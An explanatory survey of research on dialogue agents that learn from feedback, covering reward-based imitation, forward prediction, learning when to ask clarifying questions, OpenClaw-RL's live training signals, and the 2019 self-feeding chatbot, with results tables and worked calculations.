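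| Candidate | Before | RBI, "Timothy Dalton" earns 1 | REINFORCE, "Timothy Dalton" earns 1 | RBI, "Billy Madison" earns 0 | REINFORCE, "Billy Madison" earns 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timothy Dalton | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| Billy Madison | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| Darren McGavin | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.11 |

After the wrong answer, REINFORCE lowers the probability of Billy Madison without information about which other candidate is correct, so the other two gain in proportion to the probability they already had. With thousands of candidates, each would gain very little.

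Withheld rewards affect the two methods differently. On Task 6 the expected reward in this example is only 0.2, so a well-trained baseline would also be 0.2. When the teacher withholds the reward for "Timothy Dalton", the factor is $-0.2$ and REINFORCE makes the right answer less likely. The factor is 0.8 when the teacher gives the reward, so the average for right answers is 0.3 and they still gain over many exchanges. RBI ignores the unrewarded exchange, so it only misses a chance to learn from a right answer.

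In the simulations, REINFORCE performed about as well as RBI with the best exploration rate on both the stories and the film questions, so learning from failures brought no clear advantage. RBI is simpler, but it requires choosing the exploration rate, ε.

### Six rounds on the bAbI stories

Li and colleagues started with a randomly initialized network and ran six rounds of answering and retraining on Task 6, using the whole dataset as each batch. The table shows the percentage of test questions the network answered correctly after each round.

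| Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Round 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 24 | 23 | 23 | 22 | 23 | 23 |
| RBI | 74 | 87 | 90 | 96 | 96 | 98 |
| FP | 99 | 96 | 100 | 30 | 100 | 29 |
| RBI+FP | 99 | 96 | 97 | 95 | 94 | 97 |
| FP with balancing | 99 | 97 | 97 | 97 | 97 | 97 |
| FP, ε = 0.25 | 96 | 88 | 94 | 26 | 64 | 99 |
| FP, ε = 0.5 | 98 | 98 | 99 | 98 | 95 | 99 |

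Plain imitation never improves the agent, because it copies all of its own answers, right or wrong. Reward-based imitation (RBI) copies only the rewarded answers, and its accuracy rises from 74% to 98%. In each round the agent gives more right answers, so it has more rewarded answers to imitate in the next. After repeated rounds, an agent that began with no knowledge is about as accurate as Weston's RBI agent, which learned the same task by watching a student who was right half the time.

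RBI needed exploration when updates were frequent, but not here. Li and colleagues think this is because an untrained network produced the entire first batch, and its answers were varied enough to include many kinds of rewarded examples.

Forward prediction (FP), which trains the network to predict the teacher's reply, reached 99% accuracy after one round. It did better than RBI at that stage because an untrained agent is mostly wrong, and on Task 6 the teacher responds to every mistake with a sentence containing the right answer. RBI discards those sentences and also loses half of the agent's few right answers. But three rounds later, FP's accuracy had dropped to 30%.

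### Why forward prediction collapsed

Li and colleagues attribute the collapse to the agent's high accuracy. After the third round the agent got nearly everything right, so the fourth batch of teacher replies consisted overwhelmingly of variations of "yes". If the teacher always says yes, the network can predict the reply without separating right answers from wrong ones. It no longer has to keep the right answer's probability high, and it ends up giving the same output for every question.

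FP can recover from this failure because a bad agent makes many mistakes and the teacher corrects them, so the next batch again contains both kinds of reply. FP recovered to 100% in the fifth round, ran out of corrections again, and fell to 29% in the sixth.

On Task 3, where the teacher rewards every right answer, FP swung even more sharply, scoring 100%, 19%, 86%, 30%, 99% and 22%. These figures fit the explanation only loosely. An agent with 86% accuracy should still have been corrected about once in seven answers, yet its accuracy fell to 30% in the next round. On Task 6, an agent with 99% accuracy slipped only to 96%. The results include no measure of variation between runs, so it is hard to say how many corrections FP needs. Restoring the corrections prevented the collapse, which is better evidence for the explanation.

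One remedy is data balancing, which sorts the teacher's replies into groups and trains equally on each. In the simulator, where replies come from templates, the program picks a reply at random, then picks a story that received it, drawing on every story the agent has seen so far. The agent therefore keeps training on corrections from the early rounds after it has stopped making those mistakes. With balancing, accuracy stayed at 97% or above on Task 6. People's replies have no templates, so balancing them would need a program that groups sentences by meaning.

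Random exploration works by producing new mistakes for the teacher to correct. At ε = 0.5, accuracy stayed between 95% and 99%. At ε = 0.25, it fell to 26% in the fourth round of Task 6 but stayed at 88% or higher on Task 3. The exploration rate that made FP stable would be hard to justify in a working product, because customers, unlike a simulated teacher, would object to getting random answers to half of their questions.

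Adding RBI also prevented the collapse, with accuracy between 94% and 99%. Imitating rewarded answers keeps their probability high even when the teacher's replies are all alike. Adding RBI requires rewards, but not balancing or random answers.

### Ten thousand comments from crowdworkers

For the human experiment, Li and colleagues replaced the scripted film questions with questions written by crowdworkers. They first trained a memory network on 1,000 of these questions with the correct answers. The network then answered 10,000 more, and workers commented on its answers. The test set had about 8,000 worker-written questions, and they used another set of similar size to choose settings such as the learning rate.

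The workers could comment however they liked. Many of their comments resembled the scripted ones, with a yes or no, the right answer, or a hint, but others were harder to classify. When the agent named "supermarket" as a film about a supermarket, a worker replied, "There were many options and this one was not among them." When it gave "crime" as the genre of *Mystery of the 13th Guest*, a worker accepted the answer and added that the film could also count as a mystery. When it gave "fantasy" as the writer of *Coraline*, a worker explained the mistake and suggested Henry Selick and Neil Gaiman.

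Li and colleagues computed the numeric rewards from the known correct answers rather than collecting them from the workers. To measure how much the rewards mattered, they made them available for none, 10%, 50% or all of the 10,000 new exchanges. Where a reward was available, a correct answer earned 1. The table shows the percentage of test questions each method answered correctly.

| Method | No rewards | 10% | 50% | All |
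|---|---|---|---|---|
| RBI | 33.3 | 34.0 | 36.5 | 37.5 |
| FP | 35.8 | 35.8 | 35.8 | 35.8 |
| RBI+FP | 43.1 | 43.8 | 44.3 | 44.1 |

Without new rewards, RBI can use only the 1,000 labelled questions, and it scores 33.3% on the test. Rewards for all 10,000 exchanges raise that score by only 4.2 percentage points. If the agent was right about as often on the new questions as on the test, it earned rewards for roughly 3,300 answers, which it could already give. RBI had nothing to imitate on the other 6,700 or so questions, where the agent had the most to learn.

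The comments covered exactly those questions. Combining FP with imitation of the 1,000 labelled answers raised accuracy by 9.8 points to 43.1%, without any new rewards. Adding all the rewards raised accuracy by only one more point. With 8,000 test questions, each score has a standard error of about half a point from sampling alone, so the small differences along the bottom row mean little. FP alone scored 35.8%, less than RBI with full rewards, and most of the benefit of the comments appeared only when the network also had some correct answers to imitate.

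Li and colleagues also tested ordinary supervised training. A memory network trained on correct answers scored 42.9% with 5,000 questions, 47.6% with 10,000, 52.6% with 20,000 and 59.9% with 60,000. So training on 1,000 labelled questions and 10,000 comments worked about as well as training on 5,000 labelled questions, or about two and a half comments for each additional label.

"Dialogue Learning With Human-in-the-Loop" concludes that RBI+FP, and even FP alone, come close to fully supervised learning. That is reasonable for RBI+FP, although it is still about four points behind training on 10,000 labels, but FP alone is almost 12 points behind. The workers saw the correct answers before they wrote their comments, so the labels already existed, and using them directly would have worked better. The comments would save money only where a teacher could respond usefully without an answer key,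 which the experiment didn't test.

Replacing the workers' comments with scripted ones, for the same 10,000 answers, shows how much of the shortfall comes from human wording.

| Comments | FP, no rewards | RBI+FP, no rewards | RBI+FP, all rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted yes or no | 18.8 | 38.2 | 40.8 |
| Crowdworkers' comments | 35.8 | 43.1 | 44.1 |
| Scripted, half yes or no and half with corrections | 32.8 | 45.9 | 47.8 |
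| Scripted, with the right answer after every mistake | 36.1 | 47.3 | 49.4 |

When the feedback included the right answer after every mistake, RBI+FP scored 47.3%, almost the same as the 47.6% from supervised training on 10,000 labels. FP could therefore learn nearly as much from a sentence containing the answer as from the answer itself, provided the sentences followed a pattern. When combined with RBI, people's comments did less well than the scripted mixture, by about three points when no rewards were given. Li and colleagues had designed the mixture to resemble the real comments, only some of which contain the answer. They did not report how often the workers supplied it, so the three-point gap may reflect missing answers as well as varied wording.

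With yes-or-no replies alone, FP reached only 18.8%, far below the 33.3% from the initial labels. Combining the replies with those labels raised it to 38.2%, slightly more than RBI achieved with a reward for every right answer.

### One batch of human feedback

Li and colleagues collected the human teachers' comments in one batch, on the answers of a network trained only on the 1,000 labelled questions. They did not put the improved agent back in front of people to collect comments on its new answers, as a human-in-the-loop system would. The data was therefore fixed, like Weston's transcripts, although the mistakes came from a real network and the comments from real people. With only one round of comments, the experiment could not have revealed the collapse of FP seen in the simulations, which never happened before the second round.

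For a second round, Li and colleagues took their best agent trained on the scripted mixture, which had scored 47.8%, had it answer another 10,000 questions, and again gave it scripted comments. They tried five exploration rates and four levels of reward. All twenty combinations ended between 49.3% and 50.4%, a gain of about two points.

The exploration rate hardly mattered. With ε at 1, when every new answer was random, the agent still reached 49.7% or 49.8%. Li and colleagues suggest that FP learns even from incorrect answers, so finding right ones made little difference. An agent at this level also makes many mistakes without exploration, so it receives many corrections either way. The result weakens the case for having the agent learn from its own answers on this task, since it learned nearly as much from comments on random answers as from comments on its best guesses. This was presumably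 because so many of the comments contained the right answer.

The workers were also not conversation partners in the usual sense. The questions came from a separate task, and the workers who wrote comments did not need the information and had no reason to mislead the agent. Li and colleagues presented the results as evidence that a practical pipeline could start from a fixed dataset and improve through contact with people. They left never-ending learning to future research.

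### Live replies in OpenClaw-RL

*OpenClaw-RL*, a system released in March 2026, runs such a loop with a large language model. OpenClaw is an open-source personal assistant that can chat, browse the web and work with files on a user's computer. In OpenClaw-RL, a server hosts the assistant's model, records its conversations, and trains it in the background while the user keeps working. In the experiments with personal assistants, a training step starts after 16 usable samples, whereas Li and colleagues waited for 10,000.

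The system derives two signals from the message that follows each of the assistant's responses. The evaluative signal corresponds to the numeric reward. A second language model, the judge, uses the next message to classify the response as good, bad or neutral. It does this several times, and the majority label sets the reward $r$ to 1, −1 or 0. A response counts as bad if the user asks the assistant to redo or change something, or rephrases the same question. Li and colleagues had to compute rewards from an answer key, but here the judge infers them from the user's next message.

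The directive signal serves as textual feedback. If the user's message indicates what the assistant should have done, the judge turns it into a hint of one to three sentences. The system adds the hint to the original request and recalculates the probability the model assigns to each token, or piece of a word, in its original response. Tokens that become less probable are those the model would have avoided with the hint. This is the self-distillation that Song and colleagues applied to critiques, except that the model does not write a second answer.

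In the version *OpenClaw-RL* describes, training adds the two signals together for each token $a_t$:

$$A_t = r + \log \frac{p(a_t \mid s, h)}{p(a_t \mid s)}$$

Here $s$ is the conversation so far, $h$ is the hint, and $p$ is the probability the model gives the token. The quantity $A_t$ takes the place of $r - b$ in REINFORCE, so a positive value makes the token more likely and a negative value makes it less likely. The update also limits how much the model can change in one step.

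Suppose a user complains about numbered lists and the judge gives the response −1. The hint lowers the probability of the token that starts a list from 0.6 to 0.15, so the logarithm is $\log(0.15/0.6) \approx -1.39$ and $A_t$ is −2.39. It raises the probability of another token, part of a correct calculation, from 0.30 to 0.45, so that token's logarithm is 0.41 and its $A_t$ is −0.59. The reward alone would have penalised both tokens equally. With the hint, the list token is penalised more and the calculation token less.

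The first experiments involved a student who wanted homework answers that didn't look as if AI had written them, and a teacher who wanted specific and friendly comments on homework. *OpenClaw-RL* gives these scores for how well the model adapted:

| Training signal | After 8 updates | After 16 updates |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluative only | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| Directive only | 0.25 | 0.72 |
| Both | 0.76 | 0.81 |

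Rewards alone achieved little, hints alone took time to help, and combining them worked early and well. The proposed explanation is that nearly every message can be used to judge whether an answer was right, but only some contain a usable correction. In the 2016 human experiment, the combination also beat either signal alone.

The developers later changed the method, added a teaching assistant who wanted detailed grading, and counted the sessions until the model's first response satisfied a user three times in a row. When all three users shared one model, this took an average of about 10 sessions with both rewards and hints, 14 with rewards alone and 30 with hints alone. Hints alone were slower than rewards alone, the opposite of the earlier result after 16 updates. Combining them worked best in both sets of experiments, but whether rewards or hints work better alone evidently depends on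 the set-up.

When each user had a separate model, training on both signals together took an average of 15.0 sessions. Two systems that leave the model unchanged and store the user's preferences in memory each took 15.1. Training therefore took about as long as using memory for a single user, although it avoids adding stored notes to every request. Training had an advantage when several users trained the same model.

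Another language model, Qwen3-32B, played all three users and was instructed to ask for a rewrite whenever a response fell short of the user's preferences. The preferences were also easy to detect. Grading shorter than 100 tokens counted as insufficient, and phrases such as "well done!" identified a comment as friendly. The session counts measure adaptation to these preferences, not whether the homework answers stayed correct. The developers list experiments with feedback from real users as future work.

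In a closely related experiment, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) trained a model using messages from real users. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* describes their method, which uses the user's next message as the hint, without a judge. In one example, a user asks for a yes or no on whether water is wet, receives a full sentence, and complains. Once the model has seen the complaint, it assigns a lower probability to the words after "yes", so training discourages them.

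The training data consisted of about 14,000 conversations from WildChat, a collection of real exchanges with GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. Qwen3-8B's score rose from 49.3% to 51.9% on AlpacaEval 2.0, which measures how often a judge prefers a model's answers to those of a reference model. On IFEval, a test of following instructions, it rose from 83.9% to 85.0%. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained more on AlpacaEval, from 37.9% to 46.1%, but fell from 9.0% to 7.8% on a set of hard mathematics and coding prompts.

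The users in that experiment were real, but they commented on answers from other models, as in Weston's transcripts. When Kleine Buening and colleagues had a model adapt to individual users through its own answers, they simulated the users, as OpenClaw-RL's developers did. In 2016, Li and colleagues had likewise run repeated rounds only with the scripted teacher, not with human ones.

Live users could also give misleading corrections or malicious instructions, which the crowdworkers' answer key had prevented. OpenClaw-RL's developers warn that training directly on such feedback could corrupt a model, and that stronger filtering is needed before real deployment. A model trained on one person's conversations may also learn private information, which would make the model a target for attackers.

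## Learning when to ask the teacher a question (2016–2017)

In the earlier experiments, the agent had to answer every question, even when it could only guess, and the teacher helped afterwards. In *Learning through Dialogue Interactions by Asking Questions*, also presented at ICLR in 2017, Li and the same four colleagues let the agent ask the teacher a question before answering. They tested whether asking improves the agent's answers, and then whether the agent can learn when a question is worth the teacher's trouble.

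### Three reasons to ask

An agent may fail because it does not understand the question, cannot pick out the relevant fact from those it has, or lacks the fact. Li and colleagues built nine tasks around these failures, using the WikiMovies questions. In their example, the teacher asks which film Tom Hanks starred in, and the answer is *Forrest Gump*. The agent's memory also contains the fact that Hanks directed *Larry Crowne*, so the agent might wrongly answer with that film.

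In Tasks 1 and 2 the teacher misspells the question, as in "Which movvie did Tom Hanks sttar in?", and the agent does not understand it. In Task 1 the agent asks "What do you mean?" and the teacher rephrases the question without the errors. In Task 2 the agent suggests what the question might mean ("Do you mean which film did Tom Hanks appear in?") and the teacher confirms or rejects the suggestion. The simulator misspells words differently in training and in testing, so memorising the misspellings does not help.

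In Tasks 3 and 4 the question is clear and the agent has the facts, but it needs help finding the relevant one. In Task 3 it asks "Can you give me a hint?" and the teacher points to the fact that Hanks starred in *Forrest Gump*. In Task 4 the agent proposes a fact itself. If it asks whether the question relates to Hanks directing *Larry Crowne*, the teacher says no.

In Tasks 5 to 9, the simulator hides facts from the agent's memory: every fact that mentions Hanks (Task 5), every fact that mentions *Forrest Gump* (Task 6), every fact about who starred in what (Task 7), only the fact that links Hanks to the film (Task 8), or everything hidden in Tasks 5 to 7 (Task 9). The agent says "I don't know. What's the answer?" and the teacher tells it. The teacher repeats the original question after five unrelated questions and answers.

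### Training and testing with and without questions

In the first experiments, a script played the student, as in Weston's paper. Li and colleagues generated one set of training conversations in which the student always asks a question before answering, one in which it never asks, and one that mixes the two equally. The scripted student's final answers were right half the time. For each set, a network learned by reward-based imitation (RBI) from the conversations that ended in a right answer. Li and colleagues then tested each network both with and without a question before the answer.

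A memory network has no trained vector for an unfamiliar word such as "sttar", so Li and colleagues added a context version, which represents each word by the average of its own vector and those of its neighbours. The table gives the percentage of test questions this version answered correctly.

| Task | Never asks | Asks in training and testing | Asks in training only | Asks in testing only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
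| 1. Misspelt question, rephrased | 75.4 | 88.9 | 64.0 | 72.6 |
| 2. Misspelt question, reading confirmed | 74.2 | 80.7 | 64.3 | 68.4 |
| 3. Hint | 88.3 | 98.5 | 71.6 | 94.7 |
| 4. Fact confirmed | 88.8 | 98.7 | 85.2 | 95.9 |
| 5. Subject of the question missing | under 1 | 63.9 | under 1 | 22.4 |
| 6. Answer missing | under 1 | 88.5 | under 1 | 12.0 |
| 7. Relation missing | 24.1 | 89.3 | 14.3 | 30.1 |
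| 8. Single fact missing | 33.9 | 88.4 | 15.4 | 25.1 |
| 9. Everything missing | under 1 | 90.8 | under 1 | 5.8 |

Asking helped on all nine tasks, but the large gains at the bottom of the table are partly a result of the design. The agent can only choose answers from words in its memory. In Task 6, the memory contains no mention of *Forrest Gump* until the teacher supplies it, so an agent that doesn't ask can't succeed. After asking, the agent must still pick the right answer from a conversation that contains five other answers. Choosing among the six at random would give about 17%, so the score of 88.5% shows that the network learned to connect the repeated question with the earlier reply. The basic memory network stayed below 1% on this task even after asking, presumably because it had no useful vector for a title it had never encountered.

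The teacher's reply is added as a sentence to the memory for that conversation and does not change the network's weights. Li and colleagues compare the questioning agent to a student who writes down a missing fact for future use, but they tested the agent's recall only later in the same conversation.

When the test allowed no questions, an agent that had learned to ask did worse than one that had never asked. When the teacher's questions were misspelt, it scored 64.0%, compared with 75.4% for the agent that had never asked. All its training conversations on Task 1 included the teacher's clean rephrasing, so it had never practised answering from the misspelt question alone. Li and colleagues liken it to a student who has come to depend on the teacher. Mixed training largely solved the problem: the agent scored 75.1% without asking and 84.6% when it asked.

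The opposite mismatch, in which the agent first encounters questions during the test, had less consistent effects. (One line of the paper describes this condition backwards.) It lowered the basic network's accuracy on Tasks 1 to 4. Li and colleagues describe this drop as general, but the context version improved from 88.3% to 94.7% when it received hints it had never seen in training. A hint repeats the fact that contains the answer, so the network may need little practice to use it.

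In Tasks 2 and 4, these tests also gave the agent the right question to ask. In a further test, Li and colleagues had the network choose the question itself. It scored 38.2% on Task 2, compared with 34.0% for a basic network that never asked. On Task 4 it scored 48.0%, no better than the 48.2% possible without asking. Each score is the best of ten runs, so small differences mean little, but the benefit of asking about a fact evidently depends on choosing the right fact. Forward prediction (FP), used here to predict the teacher's reply to the agent's question, raised the basic network's accuracy on Task 5 from 66.0% to 74.2% but lowered it on Task 2 from 37.3% to 32.0%.

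### When a question is worth its cost

Without a penalty for asking questions, the agent should always ask, since the reply can only add information, but users would soon tire of this. In the reinforcement learning version, the agent therefore decides whether to ask, and asking subtracts a penalty $c$ from its reward. A right final answer earns 1 and a wrong one −1, so an agent that asks and then answers correctly earns $1 - c$.

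These rewards determine when asking pays. Let $p$ be the agent's chance of answering correctly without asking and $q$ its chance after asking. The expected rewards are

$$\text{without asking: } p - (1-p) = 2p - 1, \qquad \text{with asking: } 2q - 1 - c$$

so the agent should ask when

$$c < 2(q - p)$$

The factor of 2 appears because turning a wrong answer into a right one raises the reward from −1 to 1, so no question is worth more than 2. With the accuracies in the table, asking would be worthwhile at costs up to about 0.13 on Task 2 and just over 1.75 on Task 6. Li and colleagues accordingly plotted their results for costs up to 0.3 on Task 2 and up to 3 on Task 6.

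Under this rule, the agent should not ask the teacher when it already knows the answer, because $p$ is high and it has little to gain. The agent should also not trouble the teacher when a question is so hard that the reply would not help, because $q$ is then low.

The agent does not know $p$ and $q$, so it has to learn the decision from rewards. One memory network chooses whether to ask ($a_1$) and another chooses the final answer ($a_2$), with separate answering networks for conversations with and without a question. REINFORCE, the algorithm from the human-in-the-loop paper, trains them together:

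$$\nabla J(\theta) \approx (r - b)\,\nabla\bigl[\log p(a_1) + \log p(a_2)\bigr]$$

Here $r$ is the reward for the whole conversation and $b$ is the reward that another memory network predicted. The same factor $r - b$ adjusts both choices, so a right answer after a question also makes asking more likely. A lucky guess makes asking less likely, and the luck averages out only over many conversations.

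Li and colleagues got better results by training the answering networks alone for the first 8 of 16 passes through the data. This fits the rule, because an agent that cannot yet use the teacher's reply has $q$ close to $p$ and would learn that asking questions only lowers its reward.

The researchers compared three kinds of student on Tasks 2 and 6. The good student gets all the relevant facts and correctly spelt questions. The poor student always faces the task's misspellings or missing facts, and the medium student faces them half the time.

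On Task 2, the good student had no need to ask because it already understood the question. On Task 6, it asked when the cost was low, because the teacher would tell it the answer. For example, if it could answer 80% of questions correctly alone and 90% after asking, asking would be worth a cost of up to 0.2. The poor student always asked when the cost was low and asked less as the cost rose. The good student stopped asking at a lower cost than the other two students, whose accuracy fell as they stopped asking.

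These results agree with the rule, but they are limited evidence that an agent can tell which questions it needs help with. The good and poor students trained separately, so each could have followed the rule by learning a single rate of asking for all its questions. Only the medium student had reason to ask about some questions and not others, and Li and colleagues report its overall rate of asking but not the rate for each half.

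### Replies from people

Li and colleagues repeated Tasks 4 and 8 with crowdworkers, who wrote both the teacher's questions and the replies to the agent. Each task had about 10,000 conversations for training and 2,500 for testing. In one conversation, the teacher wants a film written by Joshua Close, and the agent asks about a film starring Close. The worker explains that the question was about the writer, which is more informative than the simulator's "No. That's wrong."

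The context version again did best when it asked questions in both training and testing. Its accuracy rose from 71.2% to 77.4% on Task 4, where it checks a fact, and from 30.8% to 79.7% on Task 8, where the fact is missing. Training on more than 100,000 simulated conversations, instead of the much smaller set of human ones, gave 71.4% and 78.8% on the same human test, which is clearly worse on Task 4 and about the same on Task 8. Training on both gave the best results, 79.2% and 82.5%.

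The workers did not take part in the reinforcement learning experiments, so the researchers chose the penalty for asking a question without measuring how much the questions annoyed the workers. The agent could also ask only one question per conversation, and the task fixed the form of that question, so the agent never had to decide whether it needed a hint or a rephrasing.

Another difficulty is that the teacher always knew the answer. Someone who asks an assistant about a film usually does not know it, so asking them for the answer would not help them. Users do generally know what they meant by a question, however, and recent work on language models has concentrated on asking them to clarify it.

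### Teaching language models to clarify

Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, use a reward much like the one from 2016:

$$R = \text{accuracy} - \alpha\, n - \beta\, w$$

Accuracy runs from 0 to 100, $n$ is the number of clarifying questions and $w$ is the number of words in the assistant's final answer. If the answer's length stays the same, a question is worth asking when it raises expected accuracy by more than $\alpha$. The assistant can also cover several possible meanings in one long answer. If a user asks how many national basketball championships Louisville has won, the assistant could guess that the user means the men's team, ask which team, or give both totals.

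The prompt states the two penalties, so a single model can learn to ask freely when the penalty for asking is low and sparingly when it is high. During training, a second language model plays the user. Berant and colleagues sample many conversations for each user question, find the action with the highest average reward across the question's possible meanings, and train the assistant on the best conversations in which it took that action. They use the average so that the assistant doesn't learn to skip asking because of a lucky guess.

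They trained Gemma 2 9B, a small open model from Google, and compared it with larger Gemini models that were given the costs in a prompt but did not receive this training. The table shows how often each model asked for clarification on AmbigQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, many of them ambiguous.

| Model | $\alpha = 0$ | $\alpha = 2$ | $\alpha = 20$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, trained | 54.8% | 42.7% | 18.3% |
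| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 23.6% | 34.2% | 49.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, prompted | 33.9% | 29.8% | 22.4% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash asked more questions as the penalty for asking increased. Gemini 3 Flash asked fewer, though its rate fell less sharply than the trained model's. Adjusting the overall rate is easier than choosing the right questions. In cases where raising $\alpha$ from 0 to 20 changed whether asking was the best choice, the trained model switched correctly only 45% of the time.

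In *CollabLLM*, Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) penalize questions only implicitly. They argue that language models seldom ask questions because training usually rewards each response by itself, and a question looks less helpful than an answer. Their method simulates the next few turns with a language model as the user, then scores the whole conversation for task success and engagement, with a penalty for length. A question scores well if it improves the conversation.

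After training this way on coding conversations, Llama-3.1-8B also asked for clarification on 52.8% of ambiguous questions about short passages, up from 16.3%. But it asked many more unnecessary questions too, and the share of clear questions it answered directly fell from 90.4% to 72.3%.

Wu and colleagues then had 201 crowdworkers write documents with an assistant, which gave some evidence of how questions burden users. The trained model raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time spent by 10.4% compared with the original model. Prompting the original model to ask questions made the work slower, and one participant complained that it kept asking the same ones. The trained model drew a similar complaint from a participant who said it had asked for information already given.

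Choosing what to ask is still hard for much stronger models. *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on tasks in a web browser. When simulated users put the tasks in their own words, often leaving out requirements, average task completion fell from 68.9% to 44.1%. The models could ask up to five questions per task, but only 24% of their 609 questions concerned something the user had left out. Requiring GPT-6 Astra to ask a question did not recover the loss.

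## The self-feeding chatbot (2019)

In 2019, Hancock and colleagues built the self-feeding chatbot, so called because it gathered new training examples from its own conversations. It was made for small talk, where there is no single right reply and people don't grade what others say. If the other person's response to one of its messages showed signs of annoyance, the chatbot asked what it should have said. The questioning agents of 2016 had instead asked for help before answering, and their teachers always knew the right answer.

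### One conversation through the loop

Before it chats with anyone, the agent learns from 20,000 examples taken from conversations between people. It also has a satisfaction classifier, a model that estimates from the latest exchange whether the other person is content with the agent's replies. The classifier gives a score from 0 to 1, and the agent handles each message differently depending on whether the score is above or below 0.5.

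In one conversation that Hancock and colleagues logged, a crowdworker asks, "what's the last mistake you made?" The agent replies that it has a toothpick business, and the worker objects, "that's not what i asked." The score falls below 0.5, so the agent apologises and asks what it could have said in response to the original question. (The paper's standard wording is "What should I have said instead?") The worker suggests that it could have "told me about a recent mistake". The agent saves the suggestion with the original question, thanks the worker, clears its record of the conversation and asks for a new topic.

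The worker then asks what the agent does for a living. The agent says it is a psychology major and asks the same question back, and the worker answers, "i am a student as well. i'm studying law." This time the score is above 0.5, so the agent saves the worker's message as a good reply to the message before it and continues the conversation.

Later in the same conversation, the classifier makes a mistake. The worker asks how old the agent's children are, and the agent says it is thrilled to have air conditioning again. The worker writes, "that has nothing to do with what i said." The agent responds with a remark about straightening its hair, which means the classifier scored the complaint above 0.5, so under the rule the complaint becomes an example to imitate.

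The developers periodically retrain the agent on everything collected so far. Hancock and colleagues did this once, between two rounds of conversation. The first version of the agent collected 40,000 pieces of feedback in 17,250 conversations. They retrained it on half of this feedback, and the new version collected another 20,000 pieces. The logs also provided 60,000 messages for the agent to imitate. Some workers wrote poor replies or misunderstood the instructions, but the researchers kept all the data because they expected similar noise from real users.

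### Three tasks and a shared ranking model

The agent trains on three tasks. In the dialogue task, it predicts a person's next message $y$ from the conversation so far, $x$. Most of the examples come from PersonaChat, a collection of short conversations between crowdworkers who each received a made-up profile and tried to get to know each other. Hancock and colleagues discarded the profiles, which made the task harder. The agent adds the messages it saved from satisfied partners to these examples, since they have the same form.

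In the satisfaction task, the agent predicts whether the other person is satisfied. In the feedback task, it predicts the suggestion $f$ the person will make after the agent admits a mistake. Here the conversation $x$ stops just before the bad reply, so the agent must predict "told me about a recent mistake" from the question about mistakes alone.

Hancock and colleagues describe the feedback task as an extension of forward prediction. But Weston's network received the student's answer and predicted the teacher's verdict on it, whereas the 2019 model predicts a suggestion for a better reply without receiving the bad one. This makes the task closer to imitation learning, although the examples are rather untidy. In a sample of 200 suggestions, 53% were lines the agent could have used unchanged, such as "my favorite food is pizza". Another 24.5% contained a usable line inside a longer sentence,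 14.5% were instructions ("answer the question about having children!"), and 8% offered several options.

The dialogue and feedback tasks share one ranking model. A Transformer $h$ converts the conversation into a vector, and another Transformer $g$ does the same for each candidate reply. The score of a candidate is the dot product of the two vectors, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

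$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{h(x)^\top g(y)}}{\sum_{y'} e^{h(x)^\top g(y')}}$$

Training raises the probability of the reply the person gave. The competing candidates $y'$ are the correct replies to the other examples in the same batch of 128, so nobody has to write wrong answers. For the feedback task, the same two Transformers rank suggestions instead of replies, and a marker in front of each suggestion distinguishes it from ordinary conversation. Each batch contains examples of only one task, and a weight between 0.5 and 2 controls how much each task changes the network.

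The agent's list of possible replies stays fixed, so it never repeats a suggestion or a saved message to anyone. The data it collects can improve its replies only by changing how the two Transformers rank that list.

The satisfaction classifier is a third Transformer with its own parameters, because sharing them with the other tasks gave worse results. All three models see only the last two lines of the conversation. For the classifier, these are the agent's reply and the person's reaction to it.

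### How the classifier learned to recognise annoyance

To train the classifier, Hancock and colleagues had crowdworkers chat with an early version of the agent and rate each of its replies from 1 to 5. They counted a rating of 1 as dissatisfied and 3, 4 or 5 as satisfied, and discarded replies rated 2 to separate the classes more clearly. This left 2,500 examples: 1,000 for training, 500 for choosing settings and 1,000 for testing. The agent did not ask for ratings after this stage.

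They compared the classifier with two simpler methods. One flags a mistake when the dialogue model is uncertain, meaning that its best reply has a low probability or its best two have similar probabilities. The other, which they had used during development, searches the person's message for six regular expressions (text patterns) typical of complaints, such as "not … make sense" or "what do you mean?"

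In the table, precision is the share of flagged turns in which the person was dissatisfied. Recall is the share of dissatisfied turns that the method flagged. F1 combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ as $2PR/(P+R)$.

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty: low probability for the best reply | 0.39 | 0.99 | 0.56 |
| Uncertainty: small gap between the best two | 0.38 | 1.00 | 0.55 |
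| Regular expressions | 0.91 | 0.27 | 0.42 |
| Classifier, 1,000 ratings | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Classifier, 40,000 ratings | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.90 |

The scores for uncertainty look better than they are. A method that flags every turn has a recall of 1, and its precision equals the share of dissatisfied turns, which seems to have been about 38% in this test. Its F1 is then

$$\frac{2 \times 0.38 \times 1}{0.38 + 1} \approx 0.55$$

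So the agent's uncertainty barely indicated whether it had made a mistake. When Hancock and colleagues required a precision of at least 0.5, both versions found only 4% of the dissatisfied turns. They point out that an agent may be uncertain because many replies would be acceptable. Someone who asks about seafood would accept either "Yes, I love seafood!" or "Yuck, fish is gross."

F1 also understates the usefulness of the regular expressions. They score below a method that flags everything, yet an agent using them would ask fewer than one unnecessary question in every ten it asked. Their weakness is that they miss nearly three quarters of the complaints.

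The classifier has an advantage over the uncertainty methods because it uses the person's reaction, which they ignore. Hancock and colleagues chose it because it is easier to notice a mistake afterwards than to avoid making it. But by then the agent has already annoyed someone. An agent that could predict its mistakes might have asked first, as the 2016 agents did.

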